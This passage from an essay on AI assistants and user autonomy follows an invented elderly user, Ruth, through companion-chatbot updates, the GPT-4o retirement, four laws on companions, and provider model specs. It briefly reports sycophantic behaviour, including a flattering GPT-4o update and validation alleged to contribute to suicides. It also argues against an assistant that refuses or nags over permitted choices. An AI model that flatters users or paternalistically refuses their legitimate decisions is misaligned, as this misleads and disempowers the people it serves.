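Human friendships often involve outsiders, but this doesn't threaten step 3 because those outsiders have less control than an AI provider. Parents decide a nanny's hours and can dismiss her. But Lange points out that if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire somebody else, whereas a provider can give the same companion a new temperament overnight. The provider's power covers the general range of the AI's behaviour, so the provider has it even if nobody at the company chose a particular reply.

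Lange illustrates step 4 with Edmond Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano supplies the words that Christian uses to court Roxane. Even if Roxane knew this, she couldn't hold Christian to the words, because they aren't his, and she isn't addressing Cyrano when she speaks to Christian. Likewise, knowing who writes an AI companion's lines doesn't give the user a way to challenge the writer.

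Lange sees three consequences. Suppose Ruth's assistant asks every morning how she slept. She comes to count on being asked, but nothing in the conversation has committed to asking. Lange calls this *normative hollowing*. Suppose she also tells the assistant about her quarrel with Anna. The company now decides what happens to that information, although she never confided in the company. This is *displaced vulnerability*, and because the design encouraged her to confide, Lange counts it as an example of what Mackenzie described as pathogenic vulnerability. Finally, if an update makes the assistant brusque, Ruth can't be reconciled with it, because it didn't make the change and so can't apologise for it. Lange calls this *structural irreconcilability*. The company could reverse the update, but that would be another product decision rather than a reconciliation.

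Companies might answer that their terms of service explain all this and that users know they are talking to a machine. Lange replies that users' expectations come from how the product behaves, which a disclaimer doesn't change. Similarly, a financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust can't escape responsibility by pointing to a line in the contract. Lange's reply works well against a company that uses warmth to sell subscriptions and then cites its terms to avoid responsibility for the consequences.

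The argument is less secure at step 6. Lange imagines a firm that gives notice of every change, compensates clients fairly and keeps all its contracts. Lange holds that this firm still wrongs its clients by inviting more reliance than its structure can support. But if the clients understand the terms and would accept them again, it is hard to say what they have lost. People grow attached to characters in long-running serials even though they know a writer may kill them off. Lange thinks AI companions differ because they respond, year after year, in ways that invite people to expect commitment. This seems right for users whose understanding of the arrangement fades as the conversations go on, but it is less convincing for those who have thought about the risk and decided that the companionship is worth having anyway.

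Ruth uses a general assistant that nobody designed as a companion. Lange extends the argument, in a weaker form, to providers that can foresee companion-like use and do nothing about it. These providers should either design the assistant to disengage from such use or accept the obligations that come with allowing it. If the assistant disengaged, Ruth would lose three hours of conversation a day because a company wanted to avoid responsibility for them. Accepting the obligations would respect her choice more, and probably her needs too.

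Lange proposes external checks to make up for the missing answerability. A provider shouldn't let a companion promise always to be there unless the provider is willing to back that promise. Independent reviewers could examine updates that affect established relationships, and rules could limit how companies profit from intimate disclosures. Users should get notice of changes to a companion's personality, a period to opt out, and a copy of their history to take elsewhere.

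Opt-out periods suit changes of style better than repairs. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, it used the same power that Lange criticises. A right to keep the withdrawn version for three months would have let the people who liked the flattery most go on receiving it. A provider therefore needs to be able to fix a dangerous fault quickly, and ought to explain afterwards what it did.

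Lange also notes that a companion running on the user's computer, under the user's control, would avoid the problem. Earp and colleagues describe hardware and open models that increasingly make this possible. But someone would have to maintain Ruth's computer. If Anna did, she could change what her mother's assistant said about her.

### Grief after an update

Lange's main example is Replika. In February 2023 its maker, Luka, removed erotic role-play after the Italian data protection authority raised concerns about minors, and users found that companions they had known for months had become cold and distant. Boles describes how De Freitas and colleagues compared Reddit posts from the 30 days before this update with those from the 30 days after. They did the same for ChatGPT around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, when users complained that it had become colder. They analysed 54,861 posts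 in all.

The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forum and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forum. Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become someone else. Among posts about losing an attachment, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with terms like "depressed" or "can't cope".

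The bigger rise for Replika fits its focus on intimacy, but it could have other causes. OpenAI had advertised its change in advance, while Luka's came as a surprise and took away something subscribers were paying for. The study measured words and did not diagnose anyone. People who post on a forum about a chatbot are likely to be unusually keen on it, and De Freitas says the researchers can't tell how much of the reaction came from differences between people, such as having fewer friends offline. The figures therefore show that updates can cause distress among committed users, but not how many users suffer it.

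De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI can make people more resilient, and he doesn't regard it as a problem in itself. But he warns that it exposes them to harm from what the company does. If he is right, part of the remedy is to change how companies treat attached users, and Ruth could be safer without giving up her attachment.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI intended GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o, the model that many ChatGPT users valued for its warmth. When users protested in August 2025, it restored GPT-4o within days for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that people could adjust the warmth of newer models. Users protested again under the slogan "keep4o", signed petitions and threatened to cancel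 their subscriptions.

These protests can be read as a claim to sovereignty. Adults had compared two products, preferred one and paid for it, and the company withdrew it because it thought the other was better for them or cheaper to run. Hutt's dissatisfied consumer could go elsewhere, but no other company offered GPT-4o. The group's small share of users, 0.1%, does not lessen the loss to each person in it, and on a service with hundreds of millions of users it could still include several hundred thousand people. Some of them used the model for work or for writing fiction, and had spent months learning how to get what they wanted from it.

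The protests can also be read as evidence of dependence. People described losing a friend or partner, and some begged for GPT-4o's return. The model had flattered its users excessively in April 2025, and families had sued OpenAI, alleging that its validating manner contributed to suicides. People will fight to keep a product that makes them feel understood, even if it doesn't understand them or isn't good for them. On this reading, the intensity of the protests is a reason to worry about the product and about what its users lacked before they found it.

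Huiqian Lai's *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026) supports parts of both readings. Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts from the backlash that followed GPT-5. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work, and others were attached to it as a companion. Lai found that being denied a choice turned these separate complaints into a collective protest about rights. A sample of public posts leaves out users who were relieved to move on or too distressed to write.

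The two readings conflict only if dependence cancels a person's standing to complain, which it usually doesn't. A woman who relies on a home help has more reason than most people to object when the agency withdraws the helper without asking her, and her distress wouldn't show that she should manage alone. But dependence does weaken the protest as evidence that GPT-4o was good for its users, for the same reason that we learn little from Ruth's endorsement of a wish if an agreeable assistant helped her reach it.

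Nobody can reasonably expect a company to run every model for ever, since running them costs money and an old model may have faults that the company can't fix. But fifteen days is short notice for someone who has talked to the same model every evening for a year, especially if the company knows such people exist. Ruth, who forgets announcements, would need more than an email. She might need the old and new versions side by side for a few months, and a way to move her records to the new one. If she had named someone to help her with changes like this, the company could tell that person too.

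### Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care

Lange's remedies still leave most decisions to the provider, subject to outside review. A project at Oxford aims to give the people AI affects more of a say. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at Oxford, call their approach Civic AI. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care*, it adapts Tronto's ethics of care to designing and governing AI systems. The first five principles of the 6-Pack follow Tronto's five phases of care, and Tang and Green added the sixth. The principles raise questions such as these about a service like Ruth's.

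| Principle | A question about Ruth's assistant |
|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Has anyone asked isolated users what goes wrong for them? |
| Responsibility | Who answers for it if the assistant pays a fraudulent invoice? |
| Competence | Can outsiders check how it works, and will a fault stay small? |
| Responsiveness | Can Ruth contest a mistake and have it put right? |
| Solidarity | Can she move to another service without losing her records? |
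| Symbiosis | Can the provider hand over or close the service safely? |

The sixth principle draws on the kami of Japanese Shinto, spirits that each belong to a particular place, such as a river or grove, and do not seek to rule others. Tang wants many local AI systems, each with a limited purpose, that communities can inspect, replace and switch off. This is in tension with Lange's demand for continuity, because Ruth may lose an assistant that someone can always switch off. The handover reconciles the two if somebody has planned it before the service closes.

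In a speech at Oxford in March 2026, Tang gave an example from Taiwan, where scammers had been using AI-generated advertisements with the faces of trusted public figures to swindle people. In 2024 the government sent text messages to 200,000 randomly chosen people and selected 447 of them by lottery to mirror the population. They deliberated online in 44 rooms. AI systems transcribed the discussions, sorted the arguments and identified areas of agreement, but made no decisions. The participants discussed how platforms should verify advertisers and who should pay when a fake causes a loss, and 85% of them endorsed the main proposals. Parliament changed the law within months, and according to Tang, advertisements impersonating real people had fallen by 94% within a year.

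Tang credits the fall to giving people a voice, but the new rules on advertisers presumably caused much of it, and officials might have written similar rules without an assembly. The assembly more plausibly added public consent to regulation in a country that values an open internet. It also included victims of fraud, who knew the problem at first hand.

When Tang published the talk *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care*, some readers doubted that modest local systems could survive alongside others that seek power without limit. One objected that companies racing for profit would never build such local systems, and another that the 6-Pack framework assumes AI systems already do what their makers intend. Tang answered that the framework deals with how multiple systems and communities get along, and is meant to complement work on making a single system safe. On profit, Tang replied that governments could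 offer simple public alternatives, require companies to let people take their data elsewhere, and buy only from suppliers that meet the standard.

Supporters of care ethics had their own worries. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI Conference* reports that the philosopher Anya Daly warned of "care washing", in which a system appears caring but has no caring motive behind it. Tronto, who gave the opening lecture, urged people to think of AI as an institution rather than a tool. On this view, a system that exists to extract wealth can at most look caring. That is probably too strong, since a profitable pharmacy can look after its customers well. Still, a company's use of words such as "attentiveness" proves nothing until someone has checked whether users can get a mistake corrected.

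The 6-Pack also reaches people like Ruth less easily than it reaches people like Anna. A lottery can choose a 79-year-old with memory loss, but she has to answer an unexpected text message from the government, and in a country where scams are common she may have good reason to delete it. An assembly on assistants would need other ways to find isolated users, such as sending someone to visit them.

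### What four laws do

Legislators have begun to regulate companion chatbots and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Some of their laws restrict what people can have, some give them information, and others require someone to help them.

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers effects as well as intentions, and a company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Ruth's age could bring her within the article, and her memory loss might too, but isolation alone would not. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, loneliness,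 which anyone may experience, is not a specific social or economic situation, though exploiting it might break the separate ban on manipulative techniques.

California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell people that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts that includes referring people to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours to take a break and provide some protection from sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people engaged, but legislators removed that part.

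New York's law, in force since November 2025, protects both adults and children. A companion must state that it isn't human at the start of a conversation, though it need not give this opening notice more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. Its operator must try to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer the user to help. In her three hours a day, Ruth would get one notice, or possibly two if she talked without a break.

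China has gone furthest. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. The draft barred providers from designing services to replace social life or create dependence. It required them to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence, remind users to pause after two hours, and have a human take over if a user mentioned suicide. It also required providers to help older users name an emergency contact, and to alert that person if the user's life, health or property was in danger. Services that imitated an older user's relatives were forbidden under the draft.

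| Law | Restricts choice | Informs it | Requires support |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Bans seriously harmful exploitation | No, though Article 50 deals with disclosure | No |
| California SB 243 | Limits sexual content for minors | Disclosure where people could be misled; break reminders for minors | Crisis referral |
| New York | Hardly at all | Regular disclosure to everyone | Crisis detection and referral |
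| China (December 2025 draft) | Bans imitating older users' relatives, and some design goals | Disclosure, pause reminders and notice before a service closes | Human takeover, emergency contacts |

A ban on exploitation restricts the seller far more than the user. Nobody who values their own choices has a reason to want a product that distorts those choices, so the European rule is easy to reconcile with user sovereignty. Its weakness is that somebody has to prove both the distortion and the significant harm. A gradual loss of skill, or a slight increase in loneliness over a year, would be hard to prove in any one person.

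Disclosure rules leave people free but may not help them much. Most companion users already know they are talking to a machine, and Lange argues that knowing this doesn't undo the expectations the product creates. Ruth would learn more from a notice that the company planned to replace her assistant in March. Of these four, only the Chinese draft included a similar provision.

The Chinese rules for older people are the clearest case of paternalism because they apply by age, not need. A healthy widow of 70 may want a chatbot that talks like her late husband, and she is as able to judge this as a widow of 50. Khader's objection to giving some adults less authority over their lives applies. Emergency contacts are different if the older person chooses them and decides what they are told. If Ruth names Anna, an alert about a suspicious payment is support that Ruth arranged herself. But the provider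 has to watch her closely to raise such alerts, and a company or government might use the information for other purposes.

Regulators can also do harm while protecting people. Italy's authority, which later fined Luka €5 million, first intervened out of concern for minors, but Luka's response distressed adults in other countries. An authority that orders changes to a companion shares some responsibility for how users learn of them. It could require notice and a transition period unless the danger is too urgent.

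Apart from crisis referrals and China's human takeover, these laws don't give anyone a person to talk to. They also don't provide the support that carers are due under Kittay's principle of doulia. Ruth needs the bus back more than she needs a notice every three hours, and Anna needs time off work. Earp and colleagues rightly point out that AI could help where human carers are scarce, but this will also tempt governments not to fix the shortage. If a council stops sending a home help because Ruth has an assistant, the assistant has become part of a public service. The council should then owe her what it owed before, including a way to complain, someone to visit when the assistant isn't enough, and a replacement if the provider withdraws it.

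## What an assistant that supports capacities and relationships would do

There is little law on how an assistant should reply when Ruth asks it to send Anna away. Providers deal with this in the documents that describe how they want their models to behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both now tell their models to respect people's decisions and to care about their wellbeing, which looks like a compromise between user sovereignty and its critics.

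### What the providers tell their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes the character and values Anthropic trains Claude towards. Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview". If a programmer wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks is wrong, Claude may object but should then try to fix it that way. Claude should also give weight to the user's long-term flourishing, "without being paternalistic".

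The passage on reliance applies both of these instructions. Askell and Carlsmith accept reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", since someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that dependence is bad for them. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares whether they have other support too. People already know that flattery and fostering isolation do harm, that moralising is disrespectful, and that a friend who cares encourages real connections. Claude can draw on this knowledge to avoid imposing one idea of a good life.

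OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) described the assistant as a tool and aimed to maximise users' autonomy, mostly by letting them override its defaults. OpenAI replaced that version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version's five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In Christman's terms, OpenAI has moved from respecting autonomy towards valuing it.

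The change may be smaller than it sounds, as *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the two versions similar in philosophy and in practice. The new text, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, warns against two opposite failures. One is following instructions only literally or aiming for immediate approval, which makes a model least useful in situations people didn't foresee. The other is a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants and so replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might later regret. The model can point this out and help the person reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what they will decide as their actual decision.

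OpenAI has also set limits on emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, made with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut what OpenAI defines as unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company trained the model to discourage exclusive attachment to ChatGPT. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post written from OpenAI's perspective, describes the aim as a warm personality that doesn't seek emotional bonds with users.

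The two companies' assistants could therefore treat the same person differently. A widower who wants, after careful thought, to confide only in his assistant might pass Anthropic's test of reflection, although Claude would still have reason to mention other people. ChatGPT would have reason to discourage the attachment itself. Discouragement alone does little good for someone as isolated as Ruth may be, because it doesn't give them anyone else to talk to.

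### Rules the Deferential Wife would pass

Neither company names a philosophical theory, but each passage resembles one. Hill's Deferential Wife, who gladly ranks her husband's wishes above her own, is a useful test of what the passages would miss.

| Passage | Nearest theory | What happens with the Deferential Wife |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: a right to decide within one's own purview | Narayan's thin standard | The assistant helps her do whatever her husband would like |
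| Anthropic: reliance she would endorse on reflection | Friedman's or Christman's procedural account | She endorses it gladly |
| Anthropic: encourage real connection | Ethics of care | Her marriage looks like one, so encouragement may deepen her deference |
| OpenAI: strengthen the ability to understand, choose and act | Meyers's autonomy competency | She may get better at running the house without ever considering another life |
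| OpenAI: raise considerations, then leave the decision to her | Westlund's answerability | She hears the question as one for her husband, and the assistant carries on |

Oshana would treat the wife's circumstances as part of her autonomy, but none of these passages does. An assistant following them would probably treat a wife who could leave the same as one who couldn't, unless the difference came up in conversation.

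This is mostly a good thing. A company shouldn't conclude, from some requests for recipes and a letter about moving house, that a contented woman's marriage has deprived her of self-government. But her passing these tests doesn't prove that the assistant's help has served her autonomy.

Another difficulty with Anthropic's test of reflection is that the person usually hasn't done the reflecting, so Claude has to predict what they would endorse. This is easy for the Deferential Wife, but for Ruth it depends on things Claude doesn't know. OpenAI's warning about forecasts applies here too. If Claude predicts that Ruth would regret something, it has good reason to mention it to her, but not to act as though she had changed her mind.

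Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples teach little about difficult cases because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once. The angry email is similarly fairly easy, since most people already know that it should wait until morning, but Ruth's calm request about Anna is harder.

### What care recipients, carers and young adults ask for

*The ethics of using virtual assistants to help people in vulnerable positions* (Kraaijeveld, van Heijster and colleagues, 2025) reports what 23 Dutch care recipients and 13 carers thought of a planned chatbot for requesting care. The care recipients had conditions such as intellectual disabilities, autism, brain injuries and mental disorders. People with cognitive impairments also worked on the project as researchers and helped run the focus groups.

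Participants liked the idea of a chatbot as an easier first step. Someone who is depressed may be too ashamed or frightened to telephone for help, and a chatbot might be less daunting. But ideally they wanted it to refer them to a human once it had identified the problem. One care recipient said, "I just need to see a person". Participants also worried about where their private information would go.

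Many doubted that they could explain to a machine what they needed. One said that "formulating your request for help, is a request for help in itself". Professionals said that people often ask for help with one thing, such as tax, and turn out to need help with another, such as debt. An assistant that took the request literally would fill in the tax form but not help with the debt. This is a problem for premise 2, that respecting autonomy means carrying out informed choices, and it can arise even for people who have no memory problems and are not isolated.

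The groups met between September 2022 and February 2023, when ChatGPT was either unreleased or very new. Participants expected short, standard answers and trouble with anything complicated, fears that are now badly out of date. Their wish to reach a person is probably less dated, though they were recruited largely through care organisations and related networks.

Liu and Ishfaq (2026), in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, used the ethics of care to study a much younger group. They recruited 17 Americans aged 20 to 25 with mild or moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. Each participant chose two of four situations and arranged cards to show what other people should do and what an AI should do. The researchers identified eight roles for the AI:

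| Situation | Roles for the AI |
|---|---|
| Telling someone about distress | *Prepare* the person to speak; *supply* words or evidence to take along |
| Handling a conflict | *Absorb* anger and self-doubt; *scaffold* the message |
| Learning to cope | *Configure* exercises; *step away* as skills improve |
| Getting professional help | *Empower* the patient to shape treatment; *bridge* the way to a professional |

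Many of these young adults did not want to send an AI's message unedited. One borrowed phrases but reworked them so that "whatever I say is still my words". Another wanted the chatbot to stop making the absent person "feel like a villain". A third objected to a chatbot calling something a deal-breaker, saying "let me decide that". They also described problems that can arise when people reason with a chatbot and don't share that reasoning with others. One woman researched her medication with a chatbot and stopped taking it, and her doctor never learned how she had decided.

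The study's scenarios presented participants as already wanting support, so it can't show that people prefer support to obedience. In the conflict scenario, participants read that they were turning to the chatbot "not to take your side", and in the learning scenario, they read about a plan meant to help them need the chatbot less. The study is better evidence of what good support would look like to someone who wants it.

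Some of the advice is also a poor fit for Ruth. One participant imagined the AI stepping back gradually, like taking the training wheels off a bicycle, and another thought it should perhaps stop replying when the same question kept coming up. That might suit a 22-year-old learning to handle rows with a flatmate, but Ruth may repeat a question because she has forgotten the answer.

### Four policies

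An assistant could respond to each of Ruth's requests in four ways.

- **Execute.** Do what she asked.
- **Ask once, then execute.** Ask one question whose answer could change the request, then do as she says.
- **Support.** Explain what the choice involves, offer to do it together, keep it reversible and keep other people within reach. Then carry out her decision.
- **Refuse.** Decline, and tell her so.

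Support can easily turn into steering. Kempt, Colombo and Nagel (2024), in *Human-Machine Relations and Relational Autonomy*, distinguish the two with a grid from decision theory. Its rows are a person's options, its columns are ways things might turn out, and each cell holds the value she puts on that outcome.

In their example, a woman choosing health insurance thinks she has a 20% chance of falling ill. She values going without insurance at 0 if she is ill and 10 if she stays well, so its expected value is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. Basic cover has an expected value of 4.8 and premium cover 3.6, so she goes without. To extend the example, suppose a doctor shows her that her risk is 60%. The expected value of going without falls to 4 and that of basic cover to 4.4, while premium cover rises to 4.8. She now has reason to buy premium cover, although nobody has changed what she cares about.

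Kempt and colleagues say this kind of help supports autonomy if the grid then reflects the person's own beliefs and values more faithfully. They contrast it with removing options or attaching rewards and penalties to them. Refusal removes an option, or at least the assistant's help with it. Nagging works like a small penalty, because Ruth has to hear the same speech every time she keeps to her decision. But the test doesn't cover which outcomes go in the grid. An assistant that mentioned only how hurt Anna would be could push Ruth hard without removing an option or adding a penalty.

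### "Tell Anna to stop coming"

The case for sending the message at once is that Ruth is entitled to refuse visitors, and few people would expect a 35-year-old to justify putting off her mother. But Ruth can't unsend it, and some users have regretted sending messages that Claude drafted for them.

Asking one question could catch some of these mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people ask an assistant to end a relative's visits. Twenty of them are in a temper, and ten of those change their minds when the assistant asks a question. The question makes no difference to the other 90. Asking is then worthwhile if sending a message one regrets is more than nine times as bad as answering a needless question. That is surely true for a message like Ruth's, but it wouldn't be for moving a dental appointment.

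A good question would be "What would you like Anna to know about why?" It treats the decision as made but gives Ruth an opening to mention a quarrel or say that she feels like a burden. But she may give a one-sided account, which an agreeable assistant would turn into a persuasive letter.

To support Ruth, the assistant could go further and offer to work on the message with her, using her own phrases. It could remind her that Anna keeps Thursdays free for the hospital, ask whether she wants to end the visits or pause them, and suggest a closing line such as "I'll ring when I'd like company". This would help Anna understand what Ruth wants and make it easier for Ruth to change her mind. But every alternative the assistant offers also pushes Ruth slightly towards seeing Anna. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to be considerate towards people other than the user without representing their interests.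 By that standard, the assistant can mention Thursdays but shouldn't plead for Anna.

The best argument for refusing to help Ruth end Anna's visits is that Anna may be her only remaining visitor. But Ruth could still ring Anna herself, probably in a worse mood, and she would have learned that her assistant helps only with decisions it agrees with. Refusing would be even worse if Ruth wants to end the visits because Anna frightens her.

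The assistant should therefore ask its one question and offer to help with the wording. If Ruth replies "just send it", the assistant should send it.

### "Pay my bills and answer my letters without asking me"

| Policy | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | Ruth gave clear permission and gets her time back | Mistakes pile up unseen, and she loses practice |
| Ask once: "What would you like to see afterwards?" | She can arrange a check in a minute | One answer may govern years of payments, and she may forget giving it |
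| Support: explain the risks, agree limits, send her a plain monthly list | She can spot a mistake and stop the arrangement | She has more to read, and somebody else might misuse the list |
| Refuse | The assistant can't pay a fraudster | Forgotten bills go unpaid, and she loses help that other customers get |

The case for support is strongest here, partly because the support can be light. OpenAI advises its models to favour reversible actions, keep them in proportion to the task and avoid bad surprises. Paying the usual electricity bill meets all three criteria, since the company can refund an overpayment. A letter giving up a tenancy is much harder to take back, so the assistant should read it to Ruth before posting it, unless she has clearly ruled that out.

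Personal letters are a different case. Kempt and colleagues conclude that we should not automate our relationships, even if automation elsewhere helps us to govern ourselves. If an old colleague writes to Ruth and the assistant answers without telling her, he thinks he is in touch with Ruth, but she doesn't know he wrote. She probably had the gas company in mind when she made the request, so the assistant would do well to use its one question to ask whether she also wants it to answer friends. If she does, it should at least not pretend that she wrote the replies.

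Ruth may not want a monthly list either. In the new Spec, OpenAI made the rule about controlling and communicating side effects a default that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, but noted a view that it might change little in practice. The change suits user sovereignty, but if Ruth tells the assistant to stop telling her things, she may forget that she did. The assistant could offer to print a page for her to keep by the phone, listing what the assistant pays and how to stop it. She wouldn't have to answer any questions, so the page is compatible with "without asking me", and she could throw it away.

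### "Stop suggesting that I ring people"

This request is a refusal of support, so an assistant can't answer it simply by offering more.

If the assistant does what Ruth asks, she gets some peace and the assistant shows that her "no" counts. Askell and Carlsmith list lecturing, needless warnings and condescension among the faults they want Claude to avoid, and a daily reminder to telephone somebody could be all three. Ruth could also bring the suggestions back with one sentence, but only if she remembers that the assistant used to make them. After a few months without them, she may just think that it never mentions other people.

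The most useful question is about what she wants to stop. The assistant could ask, "Shall I still remind you of calls you've promised to make?" to find out whether she objects only to its advice or to diary reminders as well. It could also ask whether she would like it to raise the matter again one day, and if she says never, it should accept that. It must not ask why she doesn't want to ring people, because that would restart the conversation she has asked to end.

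Full support is harder to justify. The assistant could explain that regular contact might do her good, or offer to place the calls with her. But she has heard this every afternoon, and hearing it again wouldn't help with her grid. Some care recipients in the Dutch study found telephoning daunting, so she might prefer help with writing a card. The assistant could mention cards if she says she misses someone, but that doesn't justify suggesting them every day instead of calls.

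Loneliness can make it harder to reach out, so the people who most need encouragement are sometimes the ones who ask the assistant to stop. But if the assistant refused Ruth's request and kept making suggestions for that reason, it would be treating every request to stop as further evidence that she needed encouraging.

The assistant should stop. It can still keep her address book up to date, pass on messages and avoid disparaging her friends. If she asks whether it thinks she is lonely, it should answer honestly, because she has refused only its suggestions. It also shouldn't apply the request to situations she can't have had in mind. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to point people towards emergency services when a life is at risk. If Ruth says she has chest pains, the assistant should still tell her to ring an ambulance.

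### When other people are the danger

Encouraging someone to turn to friends and family assumes that doing so is safe. Kempt and colleagues imagine a young pregnant woman in a very conservative community who is inclined to have an abortion. She can't afford a baby and doesn't feel able to look after one. If she told her family or most of her friends, she would risk rejection and disdain. A chatbot could help her think about what she wants, plan her finances and find a clinic. Asking whether she has talked to her mother might harm her by encouraging her to take that risk.

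They argue that a machine can therefore belong to the network of relations that supports someone's autonomy, especially when the people in that network are oppressive. They don't think it can replace people, because it matches what she types with patterns from other users instead of judging her character, and nobody can blame it if it gets her wrong. But they are too optimistic in expecting it to be a rational and less biased influence. An assistant that learned from approval might simply agree with whatever she seemed to want, and a provider or government hostile to abortion could train it to discourage her. She would then be relying on whoever controls the chatbot to become more independent of her family.

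Ruth could face the same danger if Anna shouted at her about money and kept her bank card. Sending Anna a copy of the monthly list would then help Anna control her, and a letter inviting further contact might bring the shouting back. Keeping people within reach should then mean helping Ruth contact someone she chooses, such as a neighbour, her doctor or an advice line.

The opposite mistake is also common enough to worry about, since assistants have called partners "toxic" after hearing only one side. The assistant can help Ruth without deciding whether Anna is abusive. It can take what Ruth reports seriously, avoid pressing her either to make up or to break off contact, and tell her where to get confidential advice. If Anna is only tired and short-tempered, this will have done little harm.

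### Guessing who is vulnerable

OpenAI acknowledges that an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. Ruth might never mention the friend she has lunch with every Tuesday, because she has no questions about the lunches. An assistant could easily conclude, wrongly, that she is isolated.

Even a fairly accurate test for vulnerability would mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5% of 100,000 users are losing control of their affairs. A test that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag 4,000 people who are in trouble and 9,500 who aren't, so about 70% of the people given extra questions and warnings wouldn't need them. Many of those wrongly flagged would presumably be old, disabled or living alone, since such a test would look for those signs.

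An assistant is better off basing its questions on what people ask for, whoever they are, than on a guess about how vulnerable they are. This would still miss people whose trouble builds up through small, ordinary requests. The assistant can help them by using what they have told it. If Ruth has said twice this week that she can't follow her bank statement, the assistant can offer to go through it with her without first deciding that she is vulnerable.

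### Delegation as freedom

Offering to do a task together can waste a disabled person's time. A man who types with one finger may need a whole afternoon to fill in a benefits form. If his assistant suggests that he fill in part of it to keep in practice, it is asking him to put energy into a skill he may not care about, when he might rather see a film. Like the independent living movement, he may care most about directing the help he receives.

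Help can also make people feel more autonomous without making them more self-sufficient. Vallès-Peris, Barrué and Alenyà (2026) observed nine patients with severe mobility problems at a Barcelona hospital as a robot fed them yogurt, over five snacks each. The robot could do fairly little, yet patients reported a stronger sense of autonomy. Vallès-Peris and colleagues attribute this to the robot's place in a wider network of care, since a nurse, a health assistant and a roboticist took part in every snack. Some of the effect may have come from the novelty and the attention, and the hospital excluded patients with dementia. But the study gives reason not to judge such a device only by how far it lets someone manage alone.

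The assistant should therefore offer to share a task only when the person has shown some interest in keeping the skill. Ruth might be proud of checking invoices but glad never to fill in another insurance form. The assistant can ask her, and if that is her preference, it should complete the forms without offering to share the work.

### Nagging and surveillance

Support features can fail when they are overused. One question before a drastic message is reasonable, but the same question before every message would teach Ruth to say yes without listening. Askell and Carlsmith count unnecessary check-ins on simple tasks as a fault because these make the assistant annoying and less useful. A provider could limit the number of such questions and let users turn most of them off.

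Surveillance is harder to avoid, because an assistant can notice that Ruth is finding bills more difficult only if it keeps a record of her mistakes. That record could help her doctor, but it could also help a relative who wanted a court to take away her control of her money. Privacy matters within a household too. One of the young adults in Liu and Ishfaq's study hid his past chats in case somebody saw them, and another removed people's names before asking for advice about them.

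Several participants suggested letting users choose which conversations to share with their therapist. Ruth could have a similar arrangement, with the assistant telling her first about any pattern it noticed. She could also choose to have no record. Her decline might then go unnoticed for longer, a risk many people take when they put off seeing a doctor.
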